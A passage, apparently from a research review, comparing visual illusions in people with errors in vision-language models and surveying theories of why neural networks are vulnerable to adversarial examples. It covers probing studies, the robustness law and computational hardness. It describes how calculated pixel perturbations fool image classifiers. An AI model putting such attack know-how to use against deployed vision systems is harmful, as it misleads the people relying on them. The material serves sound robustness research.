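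The reply succeeds against the claim that Western surroundings produce the illusion, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that experience changes the illusion's size. The children in India only said which line looked longer, so their illusion might have been much larger or smaller than other children's. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) has since reported "profound differences" in how people from the UK and US, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages see a range of illusions, and concludes that Amir and Firestone underrate culture. The two sides still disagree about whether experience changes the illusion's size, but neither thinks that an adult can dispel the Müller-Lyer illusion by knowing about it.

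### Expertise

Radiologists and radiographers spend years judging the size of things in misleading surroundings, so they are a good group to test for lasting effects of training. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 of them, who had read medical images for 12 years on average, with 107 students of psychology, medicine and radiography.

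Everyone judged which of two shapes was larger in four illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger among small circles than among big ones. In the Ponzo illusion, the upper of two lines looks longer because it lies between converging lines. The other two were the Müller-Lyer illusion and Shepard's tabletops, in which two identical table tops look different because they point in different directions. In the test, the two shapes always differed in size, but on the trials that counted, the illusion favoured the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a strong illusion pushes accuracy below that.

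| Illusion | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% |
| Müller-Lyer, real difference of 28–36% | 96% | 87% |
| Müller-Lyer, real difference of 4–20% | No significant difference between the groups | |
| Shepard's tabletops | No significant difference between the groups | |

The pattern fits Wincza and colleagues' explanation that experts learn to ignore irrelevant surroundings. The experts' advantage was largest for the Ebbinghaus illusion, where the misleading circles are separate from the target and easy to disregard. It was absent for the tabletops, which have no surroundings to ignore. The explanation also agrees with Mundy's finding that attention to detail weakens the Müller-Lyer illusion. But the experts still experienced the illusions, and despite 12 years of professional experience, they did not do measurably better than students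 on the harder Müller-Lyer trials.

It is unclear whether training caused the difference or whether people who judge size unusually well become radiologists. Wincza and colleagues compared 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students and found no significant difference in susceptibility, but with so few people they would probably have missed all but a very large one. Experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer, and neither did those who read more images a day. If practice steadily reduced the illusions, one would expect both groups to do better. Selection could also happen later, if people who judge size badly leave the profession. Testing the same people before and after training would be a much better way to find out whether training reduces the illusions.

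### Intelligence

Expertise in reading images is a visual skill, so it reveals little about whether intelligence weakens an illusion. Studies of children provide some indirect evidence. According to McCauley and Henrich, Americans become less susceptible between the ages of 5 and 12, as their reasoning improves, but then somewhat more susceptible up to the age of 20, though their reasoning presumably doesn't get worse. Girgus, Coren and Fraenkel, in *Levels of perceptual processing in the development of visual illusions*, tested 160 people aged 7, 9, 11 and 21. The illusion was initially larger for the younger children, but the age differences disappeared within two and a half minutes of testing. If better reasoning explained the adults' smaller illusion, 7-year-olds should not have caught up that quickly.

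### Adversarial images for people

Illusions such as the Müller-Lyer are simple drawings, whereas adversarial examples are usually photographs with a calculated pattern added. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such patterns also affect people. They designed the patterns to mislead ten image-recognition models at once, with the models' input blurred to imitate the eye. They then showed 38 people the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had them choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

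In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the models towards "dog". People chose the targeted answer significantly more often than half the time, so the pattern did more than make the picture hard to see. In another condition, one of the answers was right, and people made more mistakes with the pattern than without it. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same pattern upside down, which kept its general appearance but broke its match with the picture. In the most striking case, which involved few people, four of the six who saw an altered spider took it for a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the original.

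The main test used a perturbation budget of 32/255, the same as for the photograph of Roaccutane that misled ChatGPT. Elsayed and colleagues chose it so that a person with unlimited time would still recognise the animal. The human error is therefore unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists through minutes of careful study. A brief flash leaves little time for signals to return from higher areas of the brain to lower ones, and no time for a second look. When people have more time, the returning signals or a second look might correct the error, and neither requires deliberate reasoning.

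Smaller changes can also influence people slightly. Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* described later experiments in which people saw two versions of a picture and chose which looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. With a budget of 2/255, the pattern shifted their choices by about 2–3% from chance, and larger budgets had a larger effect. A shift of 2.5 percentage points is hard to notice because the standard error of a proportion near one half is 0.5/√n, so the shift reaches twice the standard error only after about 1,600 choices.

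These results suggest that people and image models respond to some of the same features, but the models fail much more severely. A model may confidently call a bear a truck, whereas a person who leans slightly towards "cat" when forced to choose still knows that the picture shows something else. In Elsayed and colleagues' study, the patterns caused the intended error 57% to 89% of the time in two models that the researchers had not used to build the patterns. These two models offer the fairest comparison with people because they were also new to the attack.

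Human vision might not resist an attack designed specifically for it. The usual attack methods need the strength of every connection in a network to calculate which pixel changes will most increase the model's error, and nobody has that information about a brain. The patterns tested on people so far were made for machines, which may partly explain why their effects were small.

### Measuring the lines

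People can reliably avoid being wrong about the Müller-Lyer lines by measuring them. But even after measuring, "you cannot decide to see the lines as equal", as Amir and Firestone quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He advises people to recognise the pattern, remember what it does and distrust the impression. Someone who follows this advice will give the right answer every time.

A person using a ruler still has to look, but instead of comparing two lengths, which the fins distort, they only have to see which mark lies next to the end of each line. The fins hardly affect this task because, even if they make the end of a line seem to be in the wrong place, the mark beside it should seem to move by about the same amount.

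This method works only when people know to use it. The Müller-Lyer figure is famous, so people who recognise its fins know to measure the lines, but someone who meets an unfamiliar illusion sees nothing suspicious and has no reason to measure. Radiology avoids this problem by making measurement routine. Wincza and colleagues note that imaging software includes calibrated calipers, which people reading scans use to measure tumours and blood vessels whether or not anything looks odd. They suggest that the instant feedback may also improve judgements of size made by eye. If so, most of the benefit must come early, because the experts with more years of measuring experience were no better at the illusions.

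## When a model reports an illusion, which stage is at fault?

Vision-language models often recognise the Müller-Lyer figure because their training data contains many famous illusions and explanations of them. If a model outputs that the two lines are equal, it may have compared them or reproduced the usual explanation that they are always equal. An answer that one line looks longer may also repeat what people report. Researchers therefore have to determine whether an answer comes from the image or from training data before they can attribute an illusion to any stage of processing.

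### Seeing and recalling

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on pictures that resemble ten well-known illusions but contain no trick, such as Müller-Lyer arrows whose shafts plainly differ in length. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these pictures as real illusions. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for nearly all of them. Ullman also drew simple control pictures to check that the models could answer basic questions about length or brightness, and the three models called some of those illusions too.

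Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models and people separately what a figure is actually like and how it appears. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. The team then showed GPT-4o fake versions of the illusions it had passed, in which the difference was real. It was right about the appearance but wrong about the actual figure in 81% of cases, while people got both right every time. Claude 3.5 made the same mistake in 94% of cases, but it did so almost as often when the team removed the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. Claude's errors may therefore come from a general tendency to call two shapes the same.

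Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, made this comparison with 27 illusions and 15 models. They kept the inducers and added a real difference, then made matching pictures without inducers. A model scored only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different. GPT-5 scored as follows:

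| | No real difference | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| With inducers | 91.7% | 4.5% |
| Without inducers | 96.6% | 52.2% |

Adding a real difference lowered GPT-5's score by 87 points with inducers and 44 points without them. GPT-5 detected about half of the differences when nothing resembled an illusion, so differences too small to encode can't explain most of its errors with inducers. Most likely, it recognised the figure and answered from memory despite the evidence in the image. But nobody has probed GPT-5's vision encoder, so the inducers may also have damaged the encoding.

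GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, scored 47% on the pictures with inducers and a real difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that reliance on memory grows with capability, and that some smaller models see better than larger ones. The second conclusion is doubtful, because a model that ignored the picture and always answered "different" would average 50%, scoring 100% when there is a difference and 0% when there is none. With inducers present, GPT-5 averaged 48%, GPT-5-Nano averaged 47%, and no model reached 49%. The smaller model may just have been less biased toward answering "same".

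The same problem affects an experiment in which Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on pictures with a real difference rose from 2% to 66%, which they take as evidence that it could see the differences all along. But GPT-5 also began to report differences where there were none. Its score on pictures without a difference fell from 98% to 14%, which lowered its average accuracy from 50% to 40%.

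That second error depended on the inducers. With the same prompt but no inducers, GPT-5 correctly called equal shapes equal every time. The model may have contradicted the textbook answer whenever it recognised an illusion, or the inducers may have made equal shapes register as unequal. Asking only whether two shapes are the same cannot separate these explanations, because the answer does not indicate which shape looks larger.

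Wang and Wang (2026) describe what looks like a clearer case of overriding in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*. They had Gemini Flash models draw a straight line next to a line that might be curved. The models usually put the straight line in the right place, and the suspect line bent away from it, yet they often still reported that the suspect line was straight. A person can see the bend in the new picture, but the encoder may not have registered it.

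*Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) examined models' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. It traced most errors on its test of illusions and anomalies to an initial misperception, but it also found models that described a picture correctly and then answered from textbook knowledge instead. Written reasoning is weak evidence of misperception, because a model that answered from memory could describe the picture to match its answer.

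### Twenty-five illusions and eight wordings

A better test would ask which side looks larger and check whether the answer follows the inducers. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, did this with new drawings of 25 illusions. Each came in a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the inducers. For 13 of the illusions, the reversed version moved the illusion to the other side. Watanabe showed the drawings to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking off and on, and asked about each in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer figure, these were:

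- After a false statement that the line opposite the illusion is slightly longer: which line looks longer?
- With no added information: which line looks longer?
- After a warning not to be fooled by appearances: which line looks longer?
- The physical fact: which line is actually longer?
- After stating that the picture is an illusion: which line looks longer?
- After stating what kind of illusion it is: which line looks longer?
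- After stating the illusion's name: which line looks longer?
- After stating that the lines are equal: "Even so, which line looks longer?"

Asking eight questions about each of 300 drawings, with three phrasings per question and 16 repetitions of each phrasing, gave 115,200 answers for each setting, or 460,800 across all four.

The share of illusion answers alone would be misleading, because a model might favour "top" or take "even so" as a hint to name a side. Watanabe therefore also measured

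D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other),

which is the share of answers naming a side that name the illusion's side. Because the reversed drawings switch that side, a model that always says "top" gets D = 0.5. A higher value means that the answers follow the inducers.

| | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
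| Illusion answers about appearance after hearing the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| D after hearing the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Illusions where the answers followed the inducers after hearing the truth (of 25) | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Asking for the physical fact nearly eliminated illusion answers, and asking about appearance brought them back. A person who has measured the lines can likewise say both that they are equal and that one looks longer. An illusion answer to a question about appearance isn't an error, so these answers do not show that evidence was lost, unused or overridden.

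A model's correct answers about the physical fact may not show that it saw the figure accurately. Watanabe argues that the models could see the relevant properties, because they picked the larger side in 77% to 100% of cases when the sides differed by 10%, but those differences appeared only in drawings without inducers. In every illusion drawing, the two sides were equal, so a model could have recognised the figure and answered "same" from memory. Watanabe did not test pictures with both inducers and a real difference, on which older models often failed in Sun and colleagues' study.

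Thinking strengthened the illusion answers. Haiku's answers hardly followed the inducers with thinking off but clearly followed them with thinking on. If the vision encoder created the illusions, extra reasoning should weaken them or leave them unchanged. The increase suggests that the models used thinking to work out what people see, and in a preliminary check their thinking summaries included the illusion's name and its "typical" answer. Alternatively, thinking may have helped Haiku read the drawings, since it also raised Haiku's accuracy on real differences from 77% to 100%. With thinking on, Sonnet used it in only 31% of calls, so its two settings differed less than their labels suggest. Thinking also increased the effect of the warning, the only question about appearance that reduced illusion answers.

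The models made plain mistakes on some figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases. The original Ouchi pattern seems to move when people look at it, and the models said that a control version moved or shimmered too. The most likely fault is again that knowledge of the famous figure overrode what was in the picture, but without examining the models' internals, we can't rule out that they never encoded the change.

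### An illusion that models do not recognise

Testing models on an illusion they have probably not read about can reduce the role of memory. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. Their picture had a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Four models never named the illusion in 80 attempts, although three of them named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures in most or all attempts.

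The researchers asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. The table converts both answers to a position from the top, where the right answer is 1.

| | Counting from the top | Counting from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
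| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.0 | 9.5 |

Only six people gave the right answer when counting from the top, and the models did so in two of 299 trials. All five models erred in the same direction as people, which Watanabe and colleagues emphasise, but the right answer was at the end of the column, so any error had to be in that direction. A model that always guessed the middle dot would score 6 in both columns, which is close to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's result. Sonnet tended to answer "four" whichever end it counted from, so it may have been favouring that number rather than a position in the column. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's answers are better evidence of a real bias, since both models chose dots below the middle both times.

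### Reading the model's internal activity

Qwen2.5-VL-32B has published weights, so the researchers could look for the point at which it went wrong. They began by training probes on its vision encoder. They drew 68 similar pictures with lines at 17 angles, recorded the encoder's output z for each, and fitted a rule of the form

estimated angle = w·z + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To test the rule, they fitted it to 67 pictures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for every picture. The average error was 2.2° at the end of the encoder and 2.4° where the image code enters the language part. Another probe recovered the correct dot to within about 0.6 dots on average, while the model's own answers were off by 4.2 to 5.6 dots.

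The encoder therefore preserved the line's angle. However, the researchers trained the probe on correct answers to this exact task, and the language part may never have learned to extend a line from an image code. The probe result alone is what we would expect if the model had the evidence but did not use it.

Other work has found the same gap on simple visual tasks. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on two small models' encoders solved tasks about circles and line intersections with at least 99.47% accuracy, but full models often failed at them. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) recovered the slant of a surface from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, though vision-language models do badly when asked about it. One possible reason, suggested by *VLMs Need Words* (2026), is that models use visual information much better when they can name what they see, and an ordinary line at 23.5°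 has no name.

Watanabe and colleagues think that the model did use the evidence and then overrode it. They base this on a layer-by-layer readout known as the logit lens. The language part of Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 64 layers, each of which revises a list of numbers h. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by a matrix W to score every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer l,

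pₗ = softmax(W hₗ),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result estimates what the model would say if it stopped there.

The researchers started the model's answer with "The line would hit the" and tracked the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 across the model's layers. The right answer, "1", rose steeply in layers 35–45 and briefly led, peaking at 40–50%. Later layers replaced it, and the final layer gave 4% to "1" and 29% to "5". When the answer started with "The topmost dot is the", "1" kept its lead and finished at 94%. The researchers conclude that the late layers replace a correct answer when the model treats the question as a visual judgement.

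This would be a clear case of overriding if the "1" in the middle layers came from the angle of the line. But the readout covered only the original picture, where the right answer is always 1, and the model might produce an early "1" whenever it is about to name a position. Applying the readout to a line that hits the eighth dot would show which explanation is right, because an "8" should rise in the middle layers if the number comes from the angle. The researchers had already drawn lines at other angles for their probes.

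The model also may not have relied on the "1" at all. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a model in which the word "Texas" was equally readable at two places. Swapping it for another word changed the answer 92–98% of the time at one place and almost never at the other. Watanabe and colleagues made no such edits. A similar test here could disable parts of the late layers to see whether the model then answers "1". In a comparable case, removing a few attention heads made models name the colour of a blue strawberry.

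The readout can also miss information. It assumes that a middle layer already stores its content in the format the output matrix uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a critical limitation. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the readout to image patches in late layers and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component associated with ordinary text, words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared, so the visual evidence had been there when the readout first missed it.

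### Which prompts corrected the answer

Watanabe and colleagues then tried to correct Qwen2.5-VL-32B by adding text to the question, with 20 attempts for each addition.

| Added text | Average dot named (right answer: 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| An irrelevant sentence about a library | 5.55 |
| The name "Watanabe Illusion" | 5.35 |
| A statement that the picture contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
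| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use the line's geometry | 5.20 |
| An instruction to describe the slope first | 5.10 |
| A hint that such lines usually hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| The correct answer | 1.35 |

They also tried 390 short introductions that told the model, for instance, that it was an architect or lived in dense fog. The averages stayed between 5.5 and 6.4.

These results suggest that warnings and changes of role do not help, but they provide little evidence about whether reasoning does. Every prompt told the model to answer from its "visual impression alone" and not to measure anything. The only request for reasoning was to describe the slope in words. Nobody asked the model to estimate the coordinates of the line's two ends and calculate where it would meet the column, which is the obvious way to reason about the problem.

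Giving the model the correct answer probably worked because the model copied it, even though the prompt then asked for its own independent visual estimate. People still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after learning the truth, so someone reporting what they saw would presumably still have chosen a lower dot. The researchers could have tested this explanation by stating a wrong answer, such as the ninth dot, but they did not. If the model would have copied the wrong answer as readily, stating the truth was a workaround rather than correction in use.

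### Why the truth had different effects

Stating the truth in the prompt had little effect on the Claude models but almost completely changed Qwen's answer. The studies used different models, but the wording of the questions could explain much of the difference. Claude was asked which line looked longer "even so", which it could not answer by repeating that the lines were equal. Qwen was asked which dot the line would hit, and it could answer by repeating the one the prompt had just named.

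A model may have memorized both the physical fact and the usual appearance of a famous illusion, so it can report either one when asked. For the less familiar Watanabe illusion, it has only its own estimate and whatever the prompt provides. So although asking about the physical fact worked in the first study, it may not work on an unfamiliar picture. Neither study found that knowledge or reasoning had changed how a model processed the image.

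### Have models learned how people describe illusions?

Watanabe acknowledges that the Claude models may have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data cannot separate this from an effect of the picture. Reversing the inducers rules out only the simplest form of recitation, in which a model always gives the same answer to a figure. A model that has learned that the Müller-Lyer line with outward-pointing fins looks longer can still find those fins in a reversed drawing and apply the rule. The tests with false statements leave the same doubt. When the prompt falsely stated that the side opposite the illusion was larger, 81–87% of the answers that named a side still chose the illusion's side, which either a visual effect or a remembered rule would produce.

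Sonnet's answers on the Ponzo illusion had a D of about 0.5, meaning that they did not follow the converging lines that cause the illusion. This might be a cruder form of recitation, because a model that remembered only that the upper line looks longer would produce the same result on drawings with one line above the other. The result also makes it less likely that Sonnet has a general human-like distortion of length, which should have affected the Ponzo figure too.

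Watanabe and colleagues propose a broader version of the explanation. People's descriptions of ordinary pictures reflect their perceptual biases, so a model trained on those descriptions could learn the biases and apply them to an unfamiliar figure. The Watanabe illusion would be good evidence for this if the models had shown a specifically human pattern of errors, but guessing near the middle explains Qwen's answers about as well.

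A vision encoder could distort length by itself. *MindSet* (2024) cites studies in which VGG-19 and ResNet-101, image-processing networks trained without text, roughly reproduced the Müller-Lyer effect. If a model's encoder distorts length this way, the model might report the illusion partly because of that distortion and partly because it learned from text what people say about the figure.

*MindSet* also describes a test that could show whether the encoder or the language part is at fault. Researchers train a probe to estimate line length from pictures in which the fins are scattered away from the line, then apply it to the intact illusion. If the probe overestimates the line with outward fins, the distortion is already in the encoder's representation. If the probe's estimates are equal but the model reports that one line looks longer, the language part has probably added the illusion.

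The probes in the Watanabe illusion study could not show whether the bias began in the encoder or in the language part. The researchers trained them on pictures of the same kind as the illusion, labelled with the true angles, so the probes could have learned to correct any consistent distortion in the encoder. Their accuracy is still good evidence that the encoder preserved information about the angle.

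## Why do neural networks have adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples fool even image classifiers that have no language component, so at least part of the vulnerability must come from how networks learn to process images. A model's answer about a famous illusion, by contrast, may come from text it has read. Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, with different implications for whether a more capable model would still be vulnerable.

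### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and an attacker adds a change η to the inputs, the score shifts by w·η. When no input may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, that shift is

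ε × m × n.

With n = 1,000 inputs, weights of size m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, changes aligned with the signs of the weights shift the score by 5.0. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.16. The aligned change is about 32 times as effective, even though each input moves by the same amount. This explains how a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise but fail when someone calculates a change of the same size.

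Whether a shift of 5.0 matters depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose that each of the 1,000 inputs averages 0.005 in class A and −0.005 in class B, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Any single input identifies the class correctly only 54% of the time. But the total score averages +2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The attack moves a typical A from +2.5 to −2.5, and accuracy on attacked inputs drops to about 0.1%. If each input differed by 0.2 between the classes, the average scores for A and B would be 100 apart and the attack would not reduce accuracy. Adding up inputs therefore makes a model vulnerable mainly when it relies on many clues that are each weaker than the change an attacker can make.

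Goodfellow and colleagues argue that most deep networks are close to linear, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this with an attack that calculates the slope of the network's error once and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86–90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

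*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the assumption behind this account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity explained adversarial examples, an image and its attacked version should usually share a region, but the paper found many boundaries between them, more than in a random direction. This refutes the claim that networks are linear over the whole distance of an attack. The argument about sums could still hold in a weaker form, because small changes add up if the slope keeps roughly the same direction from one region to the next. The success of an attack that calculates the slope only once suggests that it often does.

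On this account, a larger network that was still nearly linear would remain vulnerable, and additional ordinary data would only make its weights more exact. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a big enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but standard training does not optimize for that resistance.

Other explanations also start from the large number of inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested a range of networks, including some hardened against attack, and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of a network's "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of images that the network treats as the same thing, and argues that preventing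 them may require lowering that dimension. It also rejects the idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike any natural image, since other researchers have found adversarial examples within the range of natural images.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The classifier in the worked example had learned its task correctly, since its weak clues really did predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image classifiers are often in the same position. They call any function f of an image a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

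E[y × f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over ordinary images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it.

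To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each image in a training set, altered the pixels slightly until a standard classifier gave that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting images all seem mislabelled. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

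| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A fixed rule might label every dog a "cat", so a network that learned only from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new network was right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

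Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to contain mostly features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the network's design. Shared features would also explain why an attack on one model often works on another. The types of network that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

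These experiments do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images. A pattern that helps only networks trained that way would reflect the training method more than the objects in the images.

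The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be real patterns in the world that people cannot perceive, while others may be artefacts of how networks process images. Buckner compares artefacts to lens flare, which comes from the interaction between light and a camera. Flare is not part of the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. If so, a network that relies on such a pattern may be using information that people don't have. But this doesn't make its answer to an attacked image correct, because even a real pattern stops being evidence once an attacker can set it at will. The altered photograph of Roaccutane, for example, still showed Roaccutane.

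If this account is right, getting better at ordinary images does little to protect a network, and might even make it more vulnerable if it improves by finding additional fragile patterns. Training on more photographs of the same kind would reinforce those patterns, because they are useful for classifying such photographs. Adversarial training should help because it adds images in which the patterns lead to the wrong answer.

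A better reasoner could help only if the encoder also passes on more robust evidence. In the worked example, an encoder that passed on only the total would give −2.5 for both an attacked A and an ordinary B, so even a better reasoner couldn't tell them apart. A real encoder might also record the animal's shape, which the reasoner could compare with the misleading pattern.

### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

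A network can resist small changes if its output varies smoothly with its input. Mathematicians measure this by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small networks cannot both fit their training data closely and be smooth. For n training examples with d inputs each, and a network with p parameters, they show that L must be at least of the order

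√(nd / p).

A network needs roughly n parameters just to fit n training examples, but roughly nd, where d is the input dimension, to fit them while keeping its Lipschitz constant L at a small, fixed value. At fixed n and d, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower bound on L.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The network's output depends smoothly on its parameters, which are not astronomically large.
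- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them is nearly constant across most of the data. High-dimensional bell curves and spheres have this property.
- The labels are partly random, and the network fits them more closely than the best possible predictor could, which means it has memorised some of the noise.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function can rarely be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share. The chance that one given function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). If the network can represent N different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

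N × e^(−nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A network with p parameters of limited size and precision can represent N functions, where log N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke speculatively apply this law to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs with about 200,000 values each. Because those values do not vary independently, they guess that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller. By the law, a robust network would then need 10–100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1–1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet simply because networks were too small.

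That conclusion depends heavily on the guess. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. Multiplying that by 14 million gives 560 million parameters, which networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may be too low for their purpose, because data packed into a smaller space can behave as if it had more dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also raises doubt by showing that, for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

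Even if the law applies, size is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit by placing a small bump of the right height at each training example. This fit needs about nd parameters, but it outputs zero for any image far from all the examples, so it has learned nothing general. The law also does not apply if developers stop training a network before it memorises noise. The law is therefore compatible with experiments in which larger networks are more robust, but it does not predict that enlarging a network will make it robust. More training data raises the number of parameters required, provided that the network still fits the noise.

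### A robust classifier that is hard to find

Perhaps a network of the right size could resist attacks, but training cannot find the right weights. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Human vision is evidence against the first reason, since people recognise images that fool machines.

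Against the second, they prove that if a robust classifier exists, a learner can often find one from relatively few examples. The learner checks every candidate classifier and discards those that fail on the examples or on small changes to them. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2^d candidates require only about d examples. But checking 2^d candidates one by one is computationally infeasible when d is large.

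The researchers then constructed a task in which this difficulty seems unavoidable. A simple linear rule classifies ordinary examples correctly but fails under small changes. A robust rule also exists, based on a few hidden directions along which the two classes are far apart. Simple averages of the data along those directions look almost the same as they would for pure noise, so any learner that works only from averages needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to learn the robust rule. Many standard methods work this way, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later strengthened the result with a task that is hard for any efficient learner if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

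These proofs show that high accuracy and the existence of a robust solution do not guarantee that anyone can learn that solution efficiently. They don't show that classifying photographs is like the constructed tasks, in which someone deliberately hid the robust rule. If it is, neither a larger network trained in the usual way nor more examples would help, and even a large increase in computation could fail. But someone who understood the task well enough to know the hidden directions could write down the robust classifier at once.

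### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network describes an image with a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's dimension. In superposition, the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If feature i has direction vᵢ of length 1 and activity aᵢ, the layer holds the sum h of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

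vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), with the sum over all i other than j.

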